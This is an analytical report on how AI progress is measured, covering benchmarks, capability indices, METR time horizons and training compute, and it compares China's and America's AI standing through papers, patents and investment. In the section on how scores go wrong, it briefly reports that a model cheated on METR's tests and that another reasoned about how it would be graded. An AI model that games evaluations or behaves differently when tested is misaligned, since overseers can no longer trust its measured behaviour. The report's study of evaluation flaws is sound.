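Fusion researchers can compare their budgets and papers with one agreed number, the triple product. AI has no such number, because people use the same model to write code, translate letters and answer medical questions. Researchers have built several measures instead, and all of them have faults that matter when comparing counts with them.

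### How researchers score a model

The simplest measure of performance is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored by the share a model gets right. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% a few months later, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

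The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) lasts longer because it pools many benchmarks. It gives every model one capability value and every benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, s. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fits all the values together, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

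Globaia, a website that charts the index, lists a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is six points above the recent trend. A line that Epoch AI fitted to record-setting models up to June gives 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. The comparison is approximate because each refit of the index can shift earlier scores by a few points.

Arena, a public website, relies on human preference. Visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. A model rated d points above another should win a share of votes equal to

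1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI scored between 1,503 and 1,481, according to Stanford HAI. At a gap of 22 points, the top model should win only 53% of votes against the fourth. Even OpenAI's best model of early 2023, which scored 1,322, should win about a quarter of votes against the March 2026 leader. That share seems high for the older model, probably because both can answer many of the questions people ask.

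METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can finish. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average of their successful times (a geometric mean) becomes the task's length. METR then fits a curve for each model, in which the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

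1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p, as METR (2026) shows, is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

With b = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 10 hours. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

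OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, could finish tasks that take a person about two seconds. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length has been doubling every 3.6 months, according to a report in The Information summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

### How the scores go wrong

Benchmarks can become too easy. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. METR's tasks have the same problem. Understanding AI notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

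Harder tests fix this but can break the time series. Globaia used to chart a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, but dropped it in November 2026 because the new version had scores only for the newest models. For METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and results on the open-ended ones were much weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

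Test questions can also leak into a model's training data, so that it produces memorized answers instead of working them out. Concern about this led OpenAI to build a second version of ExploitBench from flaws dating from June to August 2026. Critics accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark data, which the company disputed.

Some models cheat on tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's horizon is 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). A model may also detect that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on cases where the model reasons about how it will be graded. Scores from such runs may be a poor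 guide to how the model behaves for ordinary users.

The software around a model, called a harness, can matter as much as the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes OpenAI's result on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 to the harness. The reported score was 98.6% in the draft journalists received and 99.99% in the published post.

Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so nobody could evaluate it independently. Even the public Fable 5 was hard to score, because its safety rules redirected about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index to an older model, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

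These faults distort estimates of level more than estimates of growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible source of bias that remains untested.

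Time horizons also vary widely by type of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. An analyst can therefore be fairly confident that horizons have grown very fast, but should be wary of using the chart to predict when a job will be automated.

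### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation project

None of these measures existed in the 1980s, so the fairest way to test that decade's counts is to compare them with what its projects set out to do. The most successful AI programs were expert systems, which apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules that programmers collected from specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to check customers' orders and work out which parts each computer needed. By 1986 the company estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year.

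Sales of AI products grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and publishers launched journals such as *Expert Systems* (1984) and *IEEE Expert* (1986). In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme that cost more than ¥50 billion. The ministry planned computers that would perform up to a billion steps of logical reasoning a second, and it hoped that people would be able to talk to them in ordinary language. The American military responded with a programme that cost about $1 billion over a decade, and Britain with one worth £350 million.

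Because the American and British programmes were largely responses to the Japanese announcement, the three governments' agreement about AI was much weaker evidence than an analyst would have inferred from adding up these budgets.

The Japanese project built machines with hundreds of processors. They came close to the lower end of the speed target, 100 million logical steps a second, which was about a thousand times faster than computers could manage when the project began. But they could not hold a conversation, and hardly anyone wanted them. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. The project had made good progress on a performance metric that turned out to have little to do with the capability people hoped for.

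Expert systems worked, but only on narrow problems, and they were expensive to maintain. About half of XCON's rules needed changing every year. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations became powerful enough to run the same programs. The decade's investment and papers were decent evidence that companies could automate some expert decisions, but they were a badly misleading guide to progress towards general intelligence.

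### One paper in 2012

The opposite error came a generation later. In the ImageNet competition, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each picture. The winning error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 it fell to about 15%, while the runner-up's rate was 26%. Three researchers at the University of Toronto built the 2012 winner, AlexNet, a neural network (a program that learns from examples instead of following written rules). They trained it in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. By 2015 the best networks made fewer errors than a person who had practised the task.

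AlexNet added one paper to the publication count. Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 publications the following year, most of them on methods unrelated to AlexNet. AlexNet eventually became one of the most cited papers in computer science, but it had no citations when it came out. Patents came even later than citations, and the money also came after the result, when Google bought the three researchers' company in 2013.

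A narrower count, of the methods ImageNet entrants used, would almost certainly have revealed the change. Within two years, nearly every entrant was using a neural network. A field's total paper count is a poor measure of shifts within the field, because researchers who switch methods still write about the same number of papers.

### Which series sped up?

AI capability has grown quickly since 2020, and faster since 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. The timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Other estimates of the speed-up are larger. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth in the horizon at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale.

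The table compares this with the counts. Percentages and index points measure different things, so the useful comparison is whether each series sped up.

| Series | Earlier pace | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 9% a year, 2013–2024 average | 6.3% in 2024 |
| AI patents granted | 29% a year, 2010–2024 average | 8.2% in 2024 |
| Notable AI models | 98 in 2024 | 95 in 2025 |
| World AI computing capacity | 4.8-fold in the year to September 2024 | 3.3-fold in the year to September 2025 |
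| Record ECI score | 6 points a year (non-reasoning models) | 14 points a year (reasoning models) |
| METR time horizon | About 3-fold a year before 2024 | About 10-fold a year |

Every count grew more slowly or fell while capability improved faster on both measures. An observer who relied on papers and patents would have concluded in 2024 that AI was maturing, partly because patents granted that year mostly describe work from years earlier. Corporate investment was not an early indicator either, since it jumped in 2025, after the acceleration had begun.

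The figures for computing capacity are based on estimated chip sales. Stanford HAI estimates that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, reaching the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. The slowdown in the table comes from Stanford HAI's quarterly figures and is partly an artefact, because data for some chip makers start only in 2024. But growth in capacity from Nvidia alone also slowed, from roughly 3.8-fold to 3.1-fold. Growth at either rate was a good reason to expect rapid progress, but not to expect that progress would speed up.

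The acceleration may also be narrower than the scores suggest. Reinforcement learning, the main new training method, rewards a model for correct answers, so it works best in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check them, and many benchmarks consist of such tasks. The direct measures were also slow. Epoch AI's analysis used scores up to December 2025, so it could confirm the change only about 20 months after the date it gives. But the paper and patent figures for 2024 reached readers of Stanford HAI's report even later, and they indicated the wrong direction of change.

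### Why training compute does better

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is more closely tied to performance than any of these counts. The link comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of text it learns from. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

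L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, or fragment of text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations.

A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of about 1.94. With ten times the compute, split evenly between a larger model and more data, the predicted loss falls to about 1.86. No amount of compute can reduce the loss below 1.69, so the tenfold increase cuts the avoidable part of the loss by about 30%. Another tenfold increase would cut what remains of that part by a similar proportion.

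Such formulas can predict results in advance. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from models that used no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. Nobody has forecast a model's performance that way from a count of papers. Loss is only a proxy, however, and researchers have to learn from experience how it relates to useful skills.

Meta's Llama models offer a simple check because Meta published their sizes and the amount of data used to train them. The table multiplies each model's size by its amount of training data and adds its score from Epoch AI's index.

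| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10²² | 98 |
| Llama 2-13B | July 2023 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 106 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 114 |
| Llama 3-8B | April 2024 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 116 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 123 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129 |

Within the Llama 2 family, ten times the compute added about 15 points. Llama 3-8B has about a ninth as many parameters as Llama 2-70B, but Meta trained it on far more text, so the two took similar compute, and their scores are similar. A 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored a point below the 13-billion one despite taking more compute, though the uncertainty on each score is several points.

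### Where training compute fails

The relation is much looser between developers, because some use better methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth as many as Llama 3.1-405B. Its ECI was 133, four points higher than Llama's. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a given amount of compute achieves what would have taken 2.8 times as much a year earlier, and a count of operations does not measure any of this gain.

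Claims of efficiency need checking too. Stanford HAI describes OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model, as comparable on several benchmarks to Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters. On one of those benchmarks, a mathematics competition, Stanford HAI's chart shows OLMo 3 scoring 78.1% and Grok 4 scoring 92.7%, which means the smaller model made three times as many mistakes.

Training after the main run causes a larger discrepancy. Developers first train a model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning and other methods. These later methods at first took little compute relative to their effect. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was released less than six months earlier, yet GPT-5 scored 150 on the index and GPT-4.5 scored 138. Ranking the two by compute would have put them in the wrong order, and the 12-point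 gap equals nearly a year of progress even at the faster recent pace.

The contrast between Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking is even more extreme. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The main training run for Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released that November, took about 3 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as much. Yet Grok 4 scores 147 and Kimi K2 Thinking scores 146. The true gap in compute is smaller, because the Kimi figure excludes later training, for which Moonshot has not disclosed the compute. Epoch AI also warns that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would inflate Kimi's score.

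*METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent pace of progress largely to fast growth in compute for reinforcement learning. It predicted progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending and could no longer grow faster than the rest. A doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 suggests the slowdown had not yet begun.

A model can also use more compute when it answers. According to Stanford HAI's figures, one medium-length GPT-5 request uses 8.4 watt-hours on the low setting and 21.9 on the high one, though the training compute is the same. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more compute for each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 162 on the index and GPT-5.5 scored 159. If both run on the same trained model, the extra compute raised the score by about as much as two and a half months of progress at the frontier, although the ranges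 for the two scores overlap.

The last difficulty is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size, training data or training time of several of their largest models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, probably more because of this missing data than because models stopped growing. Epoch AI can sometimes work out training compute from the hardware a company used and how long it ran.

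When that fails, it may infer the compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap in a database, but those entries can't be used to test whether compute tracks performance, because the compute figures were themselves estimated from performance.

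## China and the United States in AI: rankings that disagree

China leads the United States on three of eight common indicators of national strength in AI and trails on five. The figures below come from Stanford HAI. The rows run from the indicator that most favours China to the one that most favours the United States.

| Indicator | China | United States | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% | China, 6.2 to 1 |
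| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | China, 2.4 to 1 |
| Share of citations to AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | China, 1.6 to 1 |
| Best model's Arena rating, March 2026 | 1,464 | 1,503 | United States, by 2.7% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 | United States, 1.1 to 1 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 30 | 50 | United States, 1.7 to 1 |
| Share of forward citations to AI patents, 2010–2024 | 29.8% | 51.9% | United States, 1.7 to 1 |
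| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion | United States, 23 to 1 |

Only the Arena rating measures performance. It is based on people's votes for the better of two answers, and it puts the two countries close together. The two indicators with the widest gaps, patents and private investment, put different countries ahead.

The indicators that select for quality are less lopsided, but they also have faults. Ten years after publication, 44% of Chinese AI patents had no citations, compared with 19% of American ones, but patents mostly cite others from their own country. On the list of most-cited papers, the totals of 46 and 41 overlap because joint papers count for both countries.

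The count of notable models is hard to compare between years because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to the list. Scientific American reported from the previous year's AI Index that the United States had released 40 notable models in 2024 and China 15. Comparing those counts with the new figures for 2025, 50 and 30, would wrongly suggest that China doubled its output in a year. Stanford HAI's 2026 report states that releases fell in every major region in 2025, so the revised figures for 2024 must be above 50 and 30.

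### What the 2.7% measures

The 2.7% is the 39-point gap between the best American and Chinese models divided by the Chinese model's rating (39 ÷ 1,464). This percentage means very little, because the zero point of the Arena scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce it to 1.6% without changing any predicted vote. By the site's formula, a 39-point lead means the American model should win about 56% of votes against the Chinese one.

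A vote share this close to even can hide a large difference on hard tasks. Suppose visitors split evenly on the 88% of questions that both models answer well, and always prefer the American model's better answers to the 12% that are hard. The American model then wins only 44% + 12% = 56% of the votes.

In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found a gap of this kind (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

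The 39-point Arena gap represents roughly five months of progress, since the best American rating rose about 7.5 points a month, from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026. The gap had widened over that period, as the best Chinese model in February 2025, DeepSeek-R1, was only five points behind. Stanford HAI nevertheless concludes that the gap between the countries "has effectively closed". It also cites research suggesting that developers can raise their Arena ratings by adapting models to the site, which makes small differences even less reliable.

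### How many months behind?

Most estimates of the lag are for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best of these are Chinese, so their lag is a good guide to China's, though it may be slightly longer. In March 2026, the top Chinese model on Arena was not open-weight, and it scored ten points higher than the best open-weight model.

The estimates in the next table come from Raschka, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

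| What the test covers | Open-weight model | Lag behind the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, January–May 2026 | Best available | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Assembling furniture from photos, September 2026 | Best available | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |
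| Short cybersecurity tasks, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | UK AISI |
| Long simulated cyberattacks, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | UK AISI |

Raschka's figure depends on the day it is calculated. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day until it reached 93 on 3 December. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October. If that date is treated as the release, the initial lag was 52 days.

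China leads among open-weight models. On 3 December, the best American model of this kind, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier and about three months behind Kimi.

The lag tends to be longer on harder or less familiar tests. UK AISI's long test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the results of its 70 short tasks, because it has few such networks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

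Cost can reverse the ranking. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5, an American model released five months earlier, cost $12.50. A buyer who judges models by tasks solved per dollar might reasonably put the Chinese model first.

The lag may also grow. Export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

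### Early warning or overstatement?

China led in AI papers and patents years before its models were competitive, so some analysts regard those counts as an accurate early warning. Another reading is that paper and patent counts overstated China's position throughout, while investment figures overstated the American lead.

Testing whether these counts give early warning of capability requires a lead time, because a prediction with no date can't be proved wrong. Five years is reasonable. In 2015 the United States held 42.8% of newly granted AI patents and China less than 20%, which predicts an American lead in 2020. By 2018 China was publishing more AI journal papers than the United States, which suggests rough equality in 2023. By 2021 China led in both papers and patents, so it should have been ahead by 2026.

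| Year | Early warning, five years ahead | Counts overstate China, money overstates the US | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | United States ahead | United States ahead, by less than spending suggests | United States ahead in language models |
| 2023 | Roughly level | United States ahead, by less than spending suggests | United States clearly ahead |
| 2026 | China ahead | United States ahead, by less than spending suggests | United States ahead by about three to seven months |

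The overstatement reading is correct about rank in all three years, while the early-warning reading is correct only in 2020. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and Huawei announced a language model of similar size about 11 months later. In 2023, the best Chinese models trailed U.S. models by nearly 20 percentage points on a widely used test of knowledge, according to Scientific American. Epoch AI found that the gap between the two countries had stayed between four and 14 months since 2023.

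The early-warning reading better explains the direction of change. China was far behind in 2023 and almost level on Arena by early 2025. Someone who had watched only paper counts would have been less surprised by this than someone who had watched only investment. The overstatement reading doesn't explain why the gap narrowed. It also fits 2020 less well outside language models, since Chinese companies were already among the leaders in US government tests of face recognition.

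Since early 2025, however, there has been less support for the view that the counts give early warning of capability. China kept its large lead in papers and patents, but its models did not overtake American ones. Overall, the evidence better fits the view that the counts overstate China's capability, though comparing two countries at three dates is a weak test.

Counting only the most-cited papers would have predicted better. American researchers contributed to 64 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021, and Chinese researchers to 33. With the same five-year lead time, that correctly predicts an American lead in 2026. The American number then fell every year, to 46 in 2024, while China's barely changed until 2024, when it rose from 34 to 41. But nobody could have compiled the 2021 list in 2021, because the citations had not yet accumulated.

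### How much of a lead should the money have bought?

American private investment in AI was about 12 times China's in 2024 and 23 times in 2025. To compare these ratios with a lag in months, suppose that a country's computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, the recent world rate, and that better methods make each operation worth 2.8 times as much each year. Its effective computing power then grows about 9.2-fold a year. The time it needs to close a gap of ratio r is

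ln r ÷ ln 9.2 years

A 23-fold gap takes about 17 months to close. The gap in computing capacity is smaller, at about 7.2-fold, and takes about 11 months to close. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

Both figures are well above the lags of three to seven months in most recent tests. The calculation is rough because it assumes that both countries use equally good methods and devote the same share of their chips to their best model. But it suggests that money overstates the American lead more than chips do.

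State funding explains part of the difference between the two ratios. The Next Web (2026) notes that the 23-to-1 ratio may exaggerate the gap, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that state policy and capital support China's open-weight strategy. If Chinese guidance funds had spent all of their estimated $184 billion in the ten years to 2023, which is an upper estimate, they would have spent $18.4 billion a year. Adding that to China's private total for 2025 would reduce the ratio to about 9 to 1. However, private totals also omit what American companies such as Google spend from their own budgets, so a full count might not narrow the gap. State funding can't explain why the lag is shorter than 11 months, because a count of chips already includes those bought with state money.

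Some Chinese computing power may be missing from the count. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. That is too little to raise China's share from 10% to the roughly 20% needed to bring the expected lag down to seven months. Chinese companies can also rent computers abroad, which is harder to trace.

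### Why Chinese models stay close

Chip limits give Chinese developers a strong reason to use computing power efficiently. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, both open-weight models from the summer of 2025, each took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Alibaba's model scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI's scored 140. The ranges for the two scores overlap slightly, and gpt-oss was not OpenAI's best model, so this is only modest evidence that Alibaba's methods were better.

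Training models efficiently does not remove the shortage of chips. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own computers. China may therefore be closer to the United States in the quality of its best model than in the amount of AI it can supply.

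Openly published methods also help a country that is behind, since it can skip the experiments that failed. Chinese developers did not have to invent the transformer, because Google's researchers had published it in 2017. But publication can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI kept the training method for its first reasoning model, o1-preview, secret, and DeepSeek still released a comparable model 130 days later.

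Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, the short lag partly reflects access to American products, and Chinese companies would struggle to take the lead this way because they can copy only what a rival has already released.

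The pattern of lags offers some support for this. Efficient training and published methods should help about equally on public and private tests, yet Chinese models do noticeably worse on private ones. Distillation could explain the difference if developers mostly copy answers to familiar kinds of question, but so could tuning models to public benchmarks, which requires no copying from American companies. The crackdown that Ahmed describes may help to distinguish these explanations. If distillation matters a great deal, the lag should also grow on public tests once American companies block it.

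### What the counts showed about DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a useful test because it surprised so many people. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, set up the company in Hangzhou in July 2023. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, which came within five points of the best American model on Arena.

Investment data would not have helped anyone anticipate DeepSeek's R1. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek with its own money, and the company took no venture capital, so databases of private deals had nothing to record. The sums were also small by the industry's standards. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, would have cost $5.6 million at rental prices. That figure, which excludes staff, earlier experiments and chip purchases, equals about 0.06% of China's private AI investment in 2024.

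Patents could have given little warning of R1. Applications are usually published 18 months after filing, so one filed on the company's first day would have become public in January 2025, the month R1 came out. Chinese applicants can ask for earlier publication, so a few patents might have been visible, but they would have been hard to pick out from the roughly 98,000 AI patents granted to Chinese applicants in 2024.

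DeepSeek published fewer than 20 papers before R1, in a field that produced about 258,000 in 2024 alone. The content of those papers was far more informative than their number. In February 2024, 11 months before R1, a DeepSeek paper on mathematics described GRPO, a way of training a model to reason by comparing groups of its answers, although Stanford HAI credits R1 with introducing it. A specialist who read that paper could have learned how the company planned to improve its models, but few readers could have known that the method would work so well at a larger scale.

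National paper counts were somewhat useful because they reflected how many researchers China was training. Zegart and Johnston of the Hoover Institution later found that more than half of the researchers on DeepSeek's main papers had never left China to study or work. The counts were some evidence that a Chinese company would catch up, but they could not be used to predict which one or when.

Test scores were the clearest warning that DeepSeek could nearly match a leading American model. On a SemiAnalysis score combining four benchmarks, DeepSeek-V3, released in late December 2024, reached 94.1, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, already seven months old, reached 95.5. Most investors paid little attention until DeepSeek's R1 drew their notice a month later, when major American technology stocks temporarily lost more than $1 trillion in value.

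## How governments and forecasters use the counts, and how well it has worked

National paper counts gave some reason to expect a Chinese rival to the American AI companies. Porter, Roessner and colleagues noticed the trend two decades before DeepSeek. Their 2002 paper, *Measuring national 'emerging technology' capabilities*, compared research in 33 countries and concluded that China was already comparable to Germany, Britain and France. Governments have since paid for more elaborate systems that turn counts into judgements, and some have records good enough to check.

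### Ranking 33 countries

Porter's team started with a list of candidate technologies from RAND, an American think tank. They matched the list to subject codes in two databases of engineering and physics papers, kept the subjects where publication was strong and still growing, and counted each country's papers. The different measures agreed so closely that the team called the lack of divergence "unsettling".

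They had reason to worry, because measures that draw on the same two databases share the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right. And if a count of papers in emerging fields ranks countries in the same order as a count of all papers, it adds no information about emergence. Even so, the judgement on China has proved accurate, at least as a forecast of direction.

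*High Tech Indicators* (Porter, Roessner and colleagues, 2006) describes a broader index that the team also produced for the US National Science Foundation. Its four leading indicators were a country's commitment to competing in technology, its social and economic institutions, its technological infrastructure and its productive capacity. Each indicator combined statistics, such as the number of research scientists, with the opinions of experts, who gave 361 usable responses in 2005. The team scaled each component from 0 to 100, usually giving the leading country 100, and averaged the components.

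Unlike most such indices, this one could be tested, because its four indicators were supposed to predict a country's success in high-technology exports roughly 15 years later. After 18 years of results, the team concluded that the model needed refining. Infrastructure and productive capacity seemed to affect exports sooner than the other two indicators, and recent improvement in a country's indicators seemed to matter as well as their level. Malaysia's indicators had slipped while its exports rose sharply. Exports are also an imperfect measure of capability, because a country can export computers it assembles from imported chips.

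In 2005 the team tried replacing the expert opinions with more statistics. On the four leading indicators combined, Spain rose from 24th to 10th and Israel fell from 6th to 20th. On productive capacity alone, 18 of the 33 countries moved more than five places, and the United States overtook Japan for first place. The ranking by current exports hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two versions. The index was therefore much less stable when measuring potential, its main purpose, than when measuring what had already happened. Porter and colleagues thought the statistical version represented exports more fairly, because experts answering on a five-point scale had understated the gaps between countries. They still expected to revise it further.

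### How the weights decide who is first

The AI figures for China and the United States show how much a combined index depends on its weights. The next table scales Stanford HAI's latest counts of papers, patents and private investment so that the leader in each scores 100.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 | 100 | 41 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 100 | 16 |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | 4 | 100 |
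| Index with equal weights | 68 | 52 |
| Index with half the weight on investment | 52 | 64 |

China leads if papers, patents and investment have equal weight. The United States leads if investment's weight is above about 43% and the rest is split evenly between papers and patents. The counts provide no basis for choosing 40% over 50%. Stanford HAI has an online ranking tool that lets users set their own weights, which at least makes the choice visible.

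An analyst could instead choose the weights that best predict measured performance, but one who already has performance data for the technology being assessed needs the index less.

### FUSE: searching for emerging fields

The American intelligence programme FUSE had the harder task of finding promising fields that nobody had asked about. According to IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program*, its basic hypothesis was that emerging technologies leave "discernible traces" in papers and patents. ODNI's *IARPA Launches New Program to Enable the Rapid Discovery of Emerging Technical* (2011) names four lead contractors: BAE Systems, Columbia University, Raytheon BBN and SRI International. Their software had to read the full text of documents in English and at least two other languages, nominate emerging fields and give evidence for its choices.

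In *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*, Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues describe the BAE system, which calculated more than 200 indicators for each technical term. These included the number of organisations using the term in patents and how often authors wrote that they had "used" the thing it named. A statistical model combined 30 to 50 of the indicators to predict whether use of the term in patents would rise significantly over the next three years.

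In Chinese patents, the system found 47% of the terms that went on to rise, and 61% of the terms it flagged did rise. The figures for English patents were apparently 49% and 52%. The best individual indicators measured how fast use of a term was already growing, with correlations of about 0.5. Much of the system's success therefore came from projecting current trends forward. Phrases suggesting practical use added a little more information.

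The system's forecasts for ten computing terms show the weakness of this target. Using data up to 2007, it gave "cellular telephone", already a mass-market product, a score of 0.31 and "quantum computing" zero, because few patents had mentioned quantum computing. That may have been a fair forecast of patent vocabulary in 2010, but an intelligence agency would have wanted to hear about quantum computers. Quantum computing did rank first among the ten terms on one indicator, the number of inventors who described it as an invention.

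Columbia's team used scientific papers. McKeown, Daume and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features*, tried to predict which of 5,923 terms would spread in three leading journals, *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS*. If r is the weighted average number of papers a year that mention a term up to the forecast date, and f is the same average at the later date, the term's score is

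(1 − r/f) × (1 − 1/f)

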